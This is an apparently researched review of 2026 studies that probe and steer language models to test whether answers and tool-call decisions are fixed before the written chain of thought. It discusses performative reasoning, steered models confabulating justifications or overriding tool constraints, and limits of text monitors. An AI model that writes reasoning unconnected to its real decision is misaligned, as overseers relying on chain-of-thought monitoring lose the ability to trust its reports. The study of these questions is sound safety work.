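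Researchers can work within this limit by predicting how often each outcome will occur. In *Context-Answer Metamodels*, He and Jiralerspong (2026) trained forecasting models that take a language model's activations on the prompt and predict its average activation over the answer. Some also predict how much that average will vary between runs. On new prompts of the kind used in training, the best one's ranking of prompts by this variation had a correlation of 0.83 with the true ranking. The activations before an answer can therefore contain information about how much the answer will vary between runs.

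### Removing the reasoning and replacing it with false reasoning

A probe can predict an answer that the model could not yet give, so Cox and colleagues also tested whether the answers depended on the written reasoning. For each model and task, they took 50 questions that the model had answered correctly. In one test, they replaced the reasoning with three dots and had the model continue from "So, the best answer is:". In the other, they had OpenAI's GPT-5 edit the model's reasoning as little as possible to make it imply the wrong answer. GPT-5 left out any concluding sentence, so the model still had to draw the conclusion. Lanham and colleagues had used similar tests on an older model.

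Each cell below gives the percentage of answers that changed when the reasoning was removed, followed by the percentage that changed when it was misleading.

| Task | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 4 / 52 | 2 / 70 | 14 / 62 | 10 / 78 | 6 / 78 |
| Logical deduction | 2 / 40 | 20 / 38 | 0 / 18 | 0 / 30 | 10 / 36 |
| Social chemistry | 2 / 10 | 0 / 18 | 2 / 12 | 0 / 38 | 0 / 14 |
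| Sports | 10 / 28 | 52 / 54 | 32 / 16 | 16 / 38 | 10 / 42 |

In 18 of the 20 combinations, removing the reasoning changed at most 20% of the answers. The models would usually have given the same answer without reasoning, at least on questions they got right.

However, the dots are an imperfect way to remove the reasoning. Cox and colleagues also asked Gemma 2 9B to answer the sports questions directly, with the reasoning cut from the worked examples. The model got 78% right, compared with 89% with reasoning, so at most a quarter of the answers it got right with reasoning could have been wrong without it. But the dots changed 52% of those answers, so the dots themselves must have caused many of the changes, perhaps because they didn't match the four examples, which had full reasoning.

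On logical deduction, the mismatch is in the opposite direction. Qwen 2.5 3B lost about 11 points of accuracy when it answered directly, so at least 13% of its correct answers should have changed. With the dots, none of the 50 answers changed. Cox and colleagues suggest that the test with dots is probably easier because the worked examples still show the model how to reason about such questions.

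A weak probe doesn't show that a model still needs to reason in writing. In the three models whose probes had an AUC of about 0.7, removing the reasoning changed 2% or fewer of the logical deduction answers. If the models had really been split 70 to 30 between two answers, more of their answers would probably have changed when they had to answer again. The models may already have represented the answer in a form that a single direction could not capture, or they may have worked it out while processing the words "So, the best answer is".

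On questions about anachronisms, the probes were nearly perfect and removing the reasoning made little difference. But misleading reasoning had its largest effect on these questions, changing between 52% and 78% of the answers, so it is hard to call those answers fixed.

A better description is that the model had a default answer. On the question about Ralph's iPhone, it would have said "yes" if made to answer immediately, and its own reasoning would almost always have led to "yes" too. But if the text had said that iPhones were already on sale in 1945, the model might well have answered "no". The written reasoning could therefore influence the answer, even though it seldom changed the default in normal runs. This is consistent with the model drawing its early answer and its written facts from the same knowledge, but also with it writing the facts to suit the answer.

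Social chemistry provides better evidence that the reasoning text cannot change the answer. Reasoning did not improve accuracy on average, removing it changed at most 2% of answers, and misleading reasoning changed only 10% to 18% in four of the five models. But misleading reasoning may have changed few answers because it is harder to argue convincingly that keeping things clean is inappropriate than to insert a false date.

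Cox and colleagues note that a model that already has the right answer should perhaps give it despite a mistake in its reasoning, but the written reasoning then no longer explains the answer.

### Steering towards the opposite answer

The tests on the text do not show whether the direction found by the probe has any influence. Cox and colleagues tested this by adding αw at the layer with the best probe. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly, and steered it towards the wrong answer. When the correct answer was "yes", α ranged from 0 to −20 in steps of two, and when it was "no", from 0 to 20.

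w is the difference between the average "yes" and the average "no" activation, so an α of 1 moves an activation by the full distance between the two averages. Even the smallest α tested, 2, moves the average "no" activation past the average "yes" activation by that same distance.

The two-number example from earlier shows how steering along w differs from steering along the random comparison vectors (the orthogonal baseline). In that example, w was (2, −1) and the Iwo Jima question produced the activation (4, 1), so their product was 4 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 7. With α = −2, steering along w moves the activation to (0, 3), and the product falls to −3, on the "no" side. The vector r = (1, 2) is as long as w and at right angles to it. Adding −2r moves the activation equally far, to (2, −3), but the product remains 7. If answers flip in both cases, the size of the push alone may explain the flips.

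The random vectors flipped answers too, and their flip rate generally leveled off at around 50% as the pushes got stronger. Cox and colleagues attribute this to the model losing its ability to reason and guessing instead. About half of guesses on yes-or-no questions will differ from the model's original answers, so a push that makes the model guess on 60% of the questions should flip about 30% of its answers. Even if the model guessed on every question, damage alone should not flip many more than half.

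Steering along w was more effective than steering along random vectors for every model and task, and Cox and colleagues report that it flipped answers in over 50% of cases. The gap was widest in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, mainly because random vectors affected these larger models less. The baseline used 50 random questions for each combination of model and task, including some the model had originally got wrong. Those shaky answers probably flip more easily, so the comparison may understate the gap.

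These results call for some caution because strong pushes often made the output unreadable, and the flip rates count only the responses from which Cox and colleagues could extract an answer. Beating random directions shows that w matters, but most random directions probably don't represent any concept, so a direction for some other meaningful concept would have been a harder test.

### What the steered models wrote

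Cox and colleagues had GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, check the reasoning behind the flipped answers. It judged whether any premise was false and whether the conclusion followed from the premises. Because all of these answers were wrong, sound reasoning should not have occurred, which leaves three patterns:

- Confabulation: the model invents a false premise, and the wrong answer follows from it. Asked whether "telling on people" is appropriate, one model equated it with whistleblowing, called it commendable and answered "yes".
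- Non-entailment: the premises are true, but the answer does not follow. One model worked out that a sports car was older than a jeep and a wagon, and then accepted the statement that the sports car was the newest.
- Hallucination: at least one premise is false, and the answer doesn't follow anyway.

Cox and colleagues emphasize confabulation and non-entailment, but hallucination was the most common of the three. To check how consistently GPT-5-mini graded, they randomly sampled 200 responses it had classified. It had labeled 108 as hallucination, 47 as confabulation, 40 as non-entailment and five as sound, though those five must be errors. When it graded the same responses again, it gave 81.5% of them the same label, but this doesn't measure whether the labels were correct. Hallucination also became more frequent with stronger steering, so much of the steered models' output does look like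 the result of damage.

Cox and colleagues have a reasonable reply to the objection that damage explains all the flips. Besides the comparison with random vectors, they point to the confabulated responses. To justify a wrong answer coherently, a model has to produce a falsehood that supports it, and a model that could no longer reason would be unlikely to do this so often.

Another objection is that steering changes the content of the reasoning, which then leads to the new answer as usual. In that case, w might represent something that affects the reasoning, such as a general tendency to find things acceptable, rather than the answer itself. Cox and colleagues reply that in the cases of non-entailment, the premises remained true but the answer still changed, so steering must have affected the answer without going through the text.

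That reply has a flaw, because Cox and colleagues kept steering the model while it wrote its answer. A push towards "no" at that point could produce a "no" after any reasoning. In the sports car example, the model may have reasoned normally and then been pushed into the wrong word at the end. So when the final answer doesn't follow from the reasoning, this isn't evidence that an answer fixed at the start bypassed the reasoning.

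One remedy would be to steer the model during its reasoning and stop before the answer. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) includes a comparison of this kind in studying how emotions such as fear affect models' choices under risk. If answers to Cox and colleagues' questions still flipped when steering stopped early, the flips could not be explained by steering acting directly on the final word. The altered reasoning could still explain them, so one would also have to restore the original text and check whether the answers still flipped.

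Steering also began only with the first token after the prompt, so it never altered the activation at the colon, which the probe had used to predict the answer. The experiment shows that adding w throughout the response influences the answer, but not that the activation's value along w at the colon does. Testing that would require changing the activation at the colon alone and letting the model write freely from there.

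*Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, comes closer to this. It describes a direction, found at the last few tokens of each answer choice and the separator after it, that represents whether the choice is correct. Steering with that direction made models invent reasoning to support the choice. Since these tokens are in the prompt, an experimenter can change them without changing the tokens of the final answer. The effect was less common on questions that required step-by-step mathematics, which is consistent with the probes' weak performance on logical deduction.

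The vector w also may not represent an answer. Cox and colleagues applied the model's final conversion step to w to see which words it made more likely. Many were meaningless fragments, but "impossible" appeared for anachronisms, and "inappropriate" and "unacceptable" for social chemistry. They conclude that the probes detect general concepts such as implausibility, and that such a concept can reasonably be called the pre-committed answer when an observer could use it to predict what the model will say. Yet a model could represent an iPhone as seemingly out of place in 1945 and still change its answer during reasoning, as the large effect of misleading reasoning suggests.

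### The same tests on a reasoning model

Cox and colleagues repeated the probing and steering on GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. The AUC was still above 0.9 on anachronisms but much lower than in the other models on the remaining three tasks. Steering flipped barely more answers than random vectors did, even on anachronisms.

They suggest that reasoning models do more of the reasoning needed for an answer in the text they write, which would fit their training by reinforcement learning. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) offers some support from a related task. Its probes, which predict before generation whether a model will succeed, become less accurate as models reason for longer.

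Cox and colleagues still expect some reasoning models to settle on answers early. They argue that training might reward this, because a model that is already confident gains little from deriving the answer again, and if it makes a mistake while writing, it may do better to return to its original answer. Their results for GPT-OSS 20B do not confirm this argument.

The failed steering is weak evidence that the early signal has no influence, because the method may not suit this model. GPT-OSS 20B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many alternative components in a layer. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) left it out of the steering experiments in *Therefore I am. I Think* because they thought this design required a different technique. Their probes did, however, predict its choices to use a tool well before it began to reason. Kortukov and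 colleagues steered GPT-OSS 20B by changing its activations, but succeeded for only four of the six behaviors they tested.

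## Predicting and changing a reasoning model's choice to use a tool

Cox and colleagues found weaker early signals in the one reasoning model they tested, but Esakkiraja and colleagues could usually predict, before two other reasoning models had written any reasoning, whether they would call a tool. A tool is a program outside the model, such as a weather service or a calendar. The prompt lists the available tools and the details each one requires, and the model calls a tool by writing its name and those details in a fixed format. Other software then runs the call, so an early decision to call a tool would be a decision to act.

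### The benchmarks and the probes

The two models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, worked on requests from two benchmarks. The first, *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025), contains requests that require a tool to answer. In some, a listed tool fits and the user has given all the details. In others, a required detail is missing and the model should ask for it, or no listed tool can do the job and the model should say so. The second is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), from which Esakkiraja and colleagues took simple requests that a listed tool can handle and requests for which the listed tools are irrelevant.

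They recorded activations at nine positions, from just before the first reasoning token to the first token after the reasoning. At each position, they trained separate linear probes on a range of layers to predict whether the model would call a tool, rightly or wrongly.

Just before the reasoning began, the best probe had an AUC above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. The AUC fell sharply about 5% of the way into the reasoning, then recovered to nearly 1 by the end. In over 80% of examples, the prediction before the reasoning was the same as the prediction at the end, and the prediction at the end almost always matched the model's action.

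That agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because if a model calls a tool in about half the examples, two unrelated predictions will agree about half the time. The early and late predictions may also have differed in nearly a fifth of examples. In those, either the early probe was wrong about the model's leaning or the reasoning changed the outcome.

### The drop early in the reasoning

If a model has already chosen, that choice should still be available 5% of the way into its reasoning, so the drop needs an explanation. Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that reasoning may introduce uncertainty as a way of checking. If so, the early signal represented a provisional choice that the model then reopened, which is hard to reconcile with the model having already decided.

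But the probe may also have failed because the information was harder to find at that position. The last token of the prompt is probably the same piece of formatting in every example, and its activation has to summarize the whole request. The token 5% into the reasoning could be any word, and its activation may mostly help predict the next word. The information may still have been available to the model, since later tokens can draw on the prompt's activations through attention.

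The recovery doesn't prove that the model chose early either. Each position had its own probe, so the late probe may have used different information from the early one. By the end of its reasoning, the model has often written what it is about to do, and the late probe could be detecting that.

Forced answering, which makes the model act at once, could help explain the drop. If the model chose the same action before, during and after the drop, the drop would probably reflect where the information is stored. If its forced actions became erratic, that would mean the reasoning had made the model undecided again.

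### Steering the choice

Esakkiraja and colleagues built their steering vector as Cox and colleagues did, using the difference between the average "tool" and "no tool" activations just before the reasoning. They added multiples of it while the model processed the prompt and while it wrote. They pushed the model away from calling a tool where it had originally called one, and towards calling one where it had not. They tested each direction on 100 held-out examples per model and benchmark. The table gives the percentage of actions that changed at the weakest and the strongest push.

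| Model and benchmark | Pushed away from a call (weakest / strongest) | Pushed towards a call (weakest / strongest) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 10 / 49 | 16 / 62 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 6 / 26 | 11 / 53 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 10 / 11 | 3 / 21 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 9 / 58 | 29 / 79 |

At full strength, steering changed between 11% and 79% of actions. As a control, Esakkiraja and colleagues steered with a vector for an unrelated distinction, between true and false in a set of logic questions called ProntoQA. It changed no actions in any model or benchmark. This is a stricter test than Cox and colleagues' random vectors, though a vector for something closer to tool use, such as missing information, would be stricter still.

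However, the pushes were very large. The strengths were 4, 8 and 12, except for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL, where activations were larger and the strengths were 10, 20 and 30. If the team applied its formula as written, a strength of 4 moves an activation by four times the distance between the two averages. Yet at most 16% of actions changed at that strength.

A much smaller intervention can be enough when the model acts without reasoning first. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) turned off Qwen3-8B's reasoning, so that its first token showed whether it was calling a tool. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed in one verb, such as "write" or "discuss" a function, and kept the pairs in which the verb changed the action. They then added the average difference between the paired activations at a single layer, on the last prompt token only. This made the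 model call a tool on every held-out prompt of the "discuss" kind, and subtracting the difference stopped every call on the "write" kind. The same vector had less effect in long customer service conversations, where subtracting it removed 37% of calls and adding it caused a call in 70% of the turns that had none.

The activation at the end of the prompt can therefore control an action that follows immediately. Esakkiraja and colleagues' experiment cannot show whether it also controls an action that comes after hundreds of tokens of reasoning, because they kept steering while the model wrote its final choice, as Cox and colleagues did.

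The results suggest that some of steering's effect depends on the reasoning. The strongest steering changed 26% to 62% of Qwen3-4B's actions when it reasoned, but only 18% to 29% when it responded without reasoning. If the vector merely forced the model to write or omit a tool call, reasoning should not have made steering more effective. Steering may have changed the reasoning, which then changed the action, or its effect may have accumulated over a longer text.

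Steering also usually made the reasoning longer. In the BFCL cases where it stopped GLM-Z1-9B from calling a tool, for example, the average length rose from 623 to 1,262 tokens. The reasoning often got longer even when the action stayed the same.

For both models, on both benchmarks and in both directions, the reasoning before steering was longer on average in the examples where steering changed the action. When the team steered Qwen3-4B towards calling a tool on When2Call, the original reasoning averaged 420 tokens in the examples that flipped and 158 in those that did not. If models reason for longer when a choice is less clear, steering may mostly have changed decisions that were already close.

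### Reasoning that supports the new action

In one example, the user writes "play baby Shark", and the only available tool sets the volume. The probe estimated a 16% chance that Qwen3-4B would call it. Without steering, the model wrote that it had no function for playing audio and declined. When steered strongly towards a call, it still wrote that the request was about playing music rather than adjusting the volume. It then wrote that the user might want the song played with the available tool, and set the volume to 100.

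Steering in the other direction had a similar effect on a request for a unisex salon in Pleasanton. Without steering, the model called a search tool after five sentences. With steering, it questioned whether the tool needed a state as well as a city, wrote nearly three times as much, and asked the user for more information.

Esakkiraja and colleagues had two other language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compare each steered response with the original. The judges knew which was which, and chose the category that best described the change:

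- Seamless divergence: the model argues fluently for a different action.
- Confabulated support: it invents facts, details or user intentions to justify its action.
- Constraint override: it acknowledges an obstacle, such as an unsuitable tool, and dismisses it on weak grounds.
- Inflated deliberation: it hedges and reconsiders much more than before.
- Decision instability: it argues for one action and then shifts towards another.
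- No meaningful difference.

The judges agreed on 62% to 93% of examples, depending on the setting, far more than the one in six expected if both chose categories at random. Esakkiraja and colleagues give the chance rate as 1 in 36, but that is the probability that both judges pick one particular category at random.

On When2Call, the judges agreed on how to classify 58 examples in which steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool. They classified 53 as confabulated support and five as constraint override. Confabulation was rare when steering prevented a call. In those cases, Qwen3-4B mostly deliberated longer on When2Call, and GLM-Z1-9B mostly wavered between actions on BFCL.

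Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that the chain of thought often rationalizes the steered choice. The high rate of invention is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because invention is almost unavoidable on this benchmark. When2Call examples in which the model should not call a tool lack either a suitable tool or a required detail, so a model that calls one anyway has to stretch the tool's purpose or make up the detail. The judges could also have classified the reasoning behind unnecessary calls that the models made without steering, to test whether steering leads to more invention.

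### Whether the probe reads the prompt

A simpler explanation for the early signal is that the probe detects whether a listed tool fits the request, which is clear from the prompt alone. For example, a volume control doesn't fit the request "play baby Shark". A model needs to represent this fit to respond sensibly, and it usually acts accordingly, so a probe could predict the action from the fit even if the model had not yet chosen what to do.

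The benchmarks make the model's choice easy to predict. Ross and colleagues used requests written by people as the examples that call for a tool. They then had a language model, Mixtral 8x22B, write two variants of each request, one with a required detail missing and one that the tool could not handle. The prompt therefore determines the correct action, and its style may also reveal that action, because people wrote the requests that call for a tool and a model wrote the rest. Prediction may be even easier on BFCL, where, according to Ross and colleagues, the irrelevant tools often have little to do with the request.

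The steering results don't show whether the direction represents a decision to call a tool or a judgment that a tool fits. Steering along a "tool fits" direction would also produce more calls, because the model would misjudge the tools and then act normally on that judgment. The baby Shark example counts slightly against this second explanation, since the steered model wrote that the tool didn't match and called it anyway. The judges found similar cases among GLM-Z1-9B's steered calls on BFCL, where they agreed on constraint override in 20 of 47. Cases of confabulated support are consistent with both explanations.

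One way to tell whether a probe detects that a tool fits or that the model will call one is to test it on the model's mistakes. When no tool fits but the model will call one anyway, a probe that detects the coming action should predict a call, while one that detects fit should predict no call. Esakkiraja and colleagues trained their probes on what the models actually did, which makes this test possible, but they did not report separate results for mistakes.

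They describe about 57% of When2Call examples as tool calls and 12% as direct answers, whereas Ross and colleagues count 35% tool calls and no direct answers among the correct responses. If the first figures describe what a model did, the model made many unnecessary calls, and a probe that detected only the correct action could not have had an AUC above about 0.81. The actual AUCs are higher, so the probes would have to be detecting something more than the correct action. But the figures may differ for some other reason.

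Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, trained probes to predict mistakes in tool use. They trained one set of probes on prompts for which no tool was suitable, to predict unnecessary calls, and another on prompts that required an available tool, to predict missed calls. The correct action is the same for every prompt in each group, so a probe can't predict mistakes just by detecting which action is correct. For models that responded without reasoning, the AUC at the end of the prompt was between 0.90 and 1.00 for unnecessary calls and just as high for missed ones.

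With reasoning turned on, the same position still predicted missed calls well in four Qwen3 models (AUCs from 0.95 to 0.98). For unnecessary calls, the AUC was 0.61 in Qwen3-4B and at least 0.93 in the other three. Ke and colleagues conclude that the model decides during its reasoning to make an unnecessary call. They rely mainly on average precision, a measure better suited to rare events, which was higher at the end of the reasoning in all four models. But in one test, Qwen3-4B made unnecessary calls less than 1% of the time when it reasoned, so there were probably too few mistakes for a firm conclusion.

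Even a model's mistakes can depend on obvious features of the prompt. Without reasoning, Qwen3-4B made an unnecessary call on 53% of prompts that listed no tools, but on only 1% of those that listed one unsuitable tool. A probe that detected only whether the prompt listed a tool would therefore have an AUC above 0.8. Ke and colleagues' probe reached 0.99 on this model, so it must have detected something else too, but that may have been other features of the prompt.

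A second test is therefore to train a classifier on the text of the prompt alone. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both a classifier that counts words in the prompt and a baseline that always predicts the more common outcome. Esakkiraja and colleagues did not report a prompt-only classifier.

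*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) used a probe to study a similar choice. Qwen3-8B followed a group conversation and decided whether to speak up or stay silent. Before the reasoning, the probe predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.66, barely better than the 0.63 of a classifier that saw only the text. After the reasoning, the probe reached 0.98. Mendi and Bent also trained a version of the model to decide without reasoning. A probe at the end of the prompt predicted this version's decision with an AUC of 0.997, compared with 0.62 for the text classifier. A probe at that point can therefore predict a decision much better than the text alone, but in this task it did so only for the model trained to decide without reasoning.

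A word-count classifier would be too weak a baseline for predicting tool use, because it cannot easily tell whether a request matches a tool's description. A probe could beat it just by detecting that the model understood the prompt. A fairer baseline would be another language model that reads the request and the tool list and is trained on the same examples as the probe.

A third approach is to train separate probes for the task and the action. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) predicted from the end of the prompt whether a model would fail a task without a tool, with AUCs from 0.89 to 0.96. The same models often called tools for tasks they could do unaided, so even a clear signal of whether a tool is needed may not determine the action. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026)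 trained one probe to detect this need and another to predict the call. In the late layers at the last prompt token, the two probes' directions were nearly at right angles. Applying this method to When2Call would require a probe for whether a tool fits, and the interesting examples would be those where its predictions differed from the action probe's.

Changing the tool list is less useful for this purpose. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that kept each request the same but deleted the requested tool from the list. In the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the activation at the end of the new prompt identified the replacement tool in 9 of 13 cases, while the activation from the original prompt did so in one. The activation clearly depends on the tool list, but a decision about which tool to use would also depend on it.

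### A tendency or a decision

A probe might also detect a tendency to call a tool rather than a decision. A model has a tendency to call a tool if the prompt makes a call likely, and it has decided whether to call one if its remaining reasoning would not normally change the action. Esakkiraja and colleagues describe their steering direction as a proxy for the model's "latent propensity" to call a tool, but they also conclude that models can make decisions about actions before visible reasoning begins.

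Gong and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B had a strong tendency to call tools when it ran without reasoning. When the prompt contained the usual instructions, tool descriptions and call format, a neutrally worded coding request led to a call with an average probability of 85%. The probability fell below 1% when the request was to discuss or analyze the code. Most of the tendency came from the part of the prompt that shows how to format a call. A probe could detect such a tendency before the model had considered whether a particular call made sense.

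Ke and colleagues explicitly measured tendencies. They sampled eight responses to each prompt and kept only the prompts on which all eight were right or all eight were wrong. This removes the prompts with mixed outcomes, where reasoning is most likely to have made the difference, and makes the remaining actions easier to predict.

The high early AUCs in Esakkiraja and colleagues' study suggest that for most of their prompts, too, the model chose the same action nearly every time. They could check whether the model had already decided by repeating Cox and colleagues' test with misleading reasoning. If the model followed a plausible argument for the other action, the early signal reflected a tendency that the reasoning could still change.

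## Comparing activations, forced answers and the written text during reasoning

Boppana and colleagues tracked a model's answer throughout its reasoning, whereas a probe at the end of the prompt predicts the answer only once, before the model has written anything. They cut each response at many points and, at each cut, predicted the final answer separately with a probe, forced answering and a text monitor. They call reasoning performative when the model is already strongly confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out.

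The experiments used two large open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, and tested them on four-option multiple-choice questions. The easier questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a popular exam benchmark that covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall. The harder ones came from GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 questions in biology, chemistry and physics that require graduate-level expertise and often several steps of reasoning.

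### Three ways to predict the answer

Boppana and colleagues first tried a linear probe, which reads one token's activation. On R1's responses to MMLU, its accuracy averaged 32% over all positions, compared with about 28% for chance. Linear probes had worked well for Cox and colleagues and for Esakkiraja and colleagues, but each of those probes only had to work at one position. A probe that has to work anywhere in the reasoning will often read a comma or a word like "the", whose activation may contain nothing about the answer. Boppana and colleagues conclude that R1's answer is not available at every token.

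An attention probe avoids this problem by drawing on all the tokens so far and learning which ones to rely on. The simplest version has two learned parts: a vector q, which scores how useful each token is, and a matrix V, which turns an activation into a score for each answer option. If the activations up to the cut are x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, token *i* gets the weight

aᵢ = exp(q · xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · xⱼ)

and the scores for the options are the weighted sum

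s = Σᵢ aᵢ V xᵢ

The probe then converts the scores into probabilities, giving option *k* a probability of exp(s_k) / Σₘ exp(s_m).

Suppose three tokens have usefulness scores of 3, 0 and 0, which give them weights of 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. If the first token's activation gives option B a score of 4 and all other option scores are zero, B's total is 0.91 × 4, or about 3.6, and its probability is about 93%. A linear probe that read only the third token would give each of the four options 25%.

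Boppana and colleagues trained one attention probe per layer on partial responses of random length. The best probe for R1 averaged 88% on MMLU questions it had not seen.

An attention probe is more powerful than a linear one, so it might compute part of the answer itself instead of reading it from the activations. To test this, Boppana and colleagues trained an identical probe on random labels, and it did no better than chance. This control is weaker than they suggest, because random labels have no connection to the answers, and a probe trained on them would fail on new questions no matter how much it could compute.

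To force an answer, the team ended the reasoning at the cut point, wrote the opening of the answer format, and compared the model's scores for the four answer letters.

The text monitor was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. It received the question, the options and the reasoning up to the cut, and had to infer the model's final choice. It could answer "N/A" if the text gave no clear sign.

### Easy and hard questions

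On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer predicted both models' final answers with high accuracy from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor could not identify the answer until later. On a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe was more than 90% confident in option B before R1 had written a word. Its confidence did not change as R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

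On GPQA, all three methods started much lower and improved gradually together, especially for R1. Even so, some answers were probably available early. At the start of R1's reasoning, at least one of the probe and the forced answer was right on about 60% of the questions. If both had been guessing among the four options, at least one would have been right on about half the questions at most, even if they never picked the same option.

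Boppana and colleagues trained their probes only on MMLU, which may partly explain why the probes did poorly on the unfamiliar questions in GPQA. It can't be the whole explanation, because forced answering involves no training and produced the same contrast between the two benchmarks.

To put a number on the contrast, the team defined a performativity rate. Let P(t) be the probe's accuracy and M(t) the monitor's accuracy after a share *t* of the reasoning. The team fitted a smooth curve to each, compared their slopes in every 5% of the reasoning, and averaged the differences:

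rate = average of |P′(t) − M′(t)|

If the probe stays at 90% while the monitor climbs steadily from 40% to 90%, the slopes are 0 and 0.5, and the rate is 0.5. If they climb together from 30% to 90%, the rate is 0. The team also calculated the rate with forced answers in place of the probe.

| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
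| R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

As long as the monitor gains on the probe throughout, the average difference in slope equals the amount by which the gap between them shrinks:

rate = [P(0) − M(0)] − [P(1) − M(1)]

On this reading, R1's rate of 0.417 on MMLU means the probe's lead over the monitor was about 42 percentage points larger at the start of the reasoning than at the end.

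The measure can miss a constant gap, since the rate would be zero even if the probe stayed 40 points more accurate than the monitor throughout. The low rate for R1 on GPQA is convincing only because the accuracy curves are also close together. For GPT-OSS, the rate on GPQA is about half its rate on MMLU, so the claim that hard questions produce genuine reasoning fits R1 much better than GPT-OSS.

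### How much the monitor could have missed

The rate depends on how well the monitor does early on, so a monitor that misses cues in the text will make reasoning seem more performative than it is. Boppana and colleagues gave theirs cautious instructions. They told it not to solve the question itself, to treat any discussion of an option as neutral unless the text expressed a judgment such as "this seems correct", and to answer "N/A" when in doubt rather than guess too early.

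This caution was justified because Gemini and R1 can both answer most MMLU questions unaided. A monitor that solved the question itself would usually name R1's final answer without reading any of the reasoning, so its accuracy would not be evidence about the text.

But the instructions also made the monitor resemble the open questions in the 1997 card game experiment. If R1 describes option B in detail and mentions the others only briefly, a careful reader might think B is 60% likely, but the monitor should still answer "N/A".

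The scoring may widen the gap further. The probe always picks an option, so it is right about a quarter of the time even with no information. If "N/A" counts as an error, a monitor that abstains on 60% of responses loses the 15 points it could have gained by guessing at random. The probe was also trained on thousands of labeled responses, while the monitor had only its instructions.

The comparison is more reliable on timing, because all three methods use the same response, cut off at the same point. However, they measure slightly different things. The probe predicts the eventual answer, the forced answer is what the model would choose at that point, and the monitor checks the text for signs of a preference.

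A fairer text reader would give probabilities instead of "N/A" and train on the same partial responses as the probe. Comparing it with a second reader trained on only the question and the options would show how much the reasoning reveals about the answer beyond what subject knowledge can predict. If the first reader did as well as the probe at the same early cut, the text up to that point would have contained the answer and Gemini would have failed to detect it. If the probe still did better than both readers, the activations would contain information that neither reader could find in the text.

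Nobody seems to have run such a test on R1's or GPT-OSS's responses, although Boppana and colleagues have published the responses together with all three sets of predictions. Studies of other tasks suggest that it could make a difference. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues built nine tasks, such as predicting a model's future actions, to compare ways of analyzing a chain of thought. Classifiers that only count words often did better than language models given the same text with instructions and a few examples, so the text contained useful information that the prompted models did not use.

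*Monitoring Monitorability*, a study from OpenAI, found that a weak monitor caught more when it could reason for longer, and that the extra reasoning helped more when the monitor could read the chain of thought of the model it was monitoring.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) comes closest to the comparison needed to follow up Boppana and colleagues' result. At fixed points in a chain of thought, it compares how well text monitors and an activation probe predict whether the model's continuation will be unsafe. The probe was the best predictor overall. After the model was trained to write more readable reasoning, the text monitors were nearly as accurate as the probe had been on the original model. Because the training improved the text and not the monitors, this does not show how much a better monitor could have found in the original text.

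In one of the study's examples, the monitor badly misjudged the text before the training. The prompt concerned bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed. The monitor was right about 9 of 33 partial chains of thought. Only 5 of the 33 led to an unsafe continuation, so answering "safe" every time would have been right 28 times. After the training, the monitor was right about 31 of 35, compared with 30 for always answering "safe". The low first score therefore reflects a strong bias in the monitor as well as any lack of information in the text.

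### What an early prediction detects

The monitor's insensitivity can't explain why the probe and the forced answer did so well at the start of the MMLU questions. But the probe may detect the correct option rather than R1's choice, and these differ only on questions where R1 answers incorrectly or changes its answer.

In one such case, R1 was asked what a line of code would print in Python 3. The probe first predicted option B, which would be correct in the older Python 2, and its confidence in B rose to 90% as R1 worked through the options. At step 38, R1 considered the difference between the versions and corrected itself. The probe's prediction changed too, so here it was tracking the answer R1 favored at the time, not the correct one.

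The example also shows that a model may not have settled on an answer even when a probe predicts it confidently. After the 90% reading, R1 changed its answer because of something it wrote. Over many questions, the probe's confidence was well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the predictions it made with 90% confidence were right. The other 10% include cases like this one.

Boppana and colleagues did not steer the models, so their experiment cannot show that the signal the probe detected causes the answer. It does support the claim that, on many MMLU questions, before the text stated the answer, the probe could decode it from the activations and the model could produce it when forced to answer.

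*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* similarly estimates when nine models commit to an answer internally and when they state it, on seven sets of reasoning problems. One of its checks on these estimates is causal, removing a direction from the activations and observing the effect. On average, the internal commitment and the written answer were aligned on only 61.9% of reasoning steps.

### Backtracking and changes of mind

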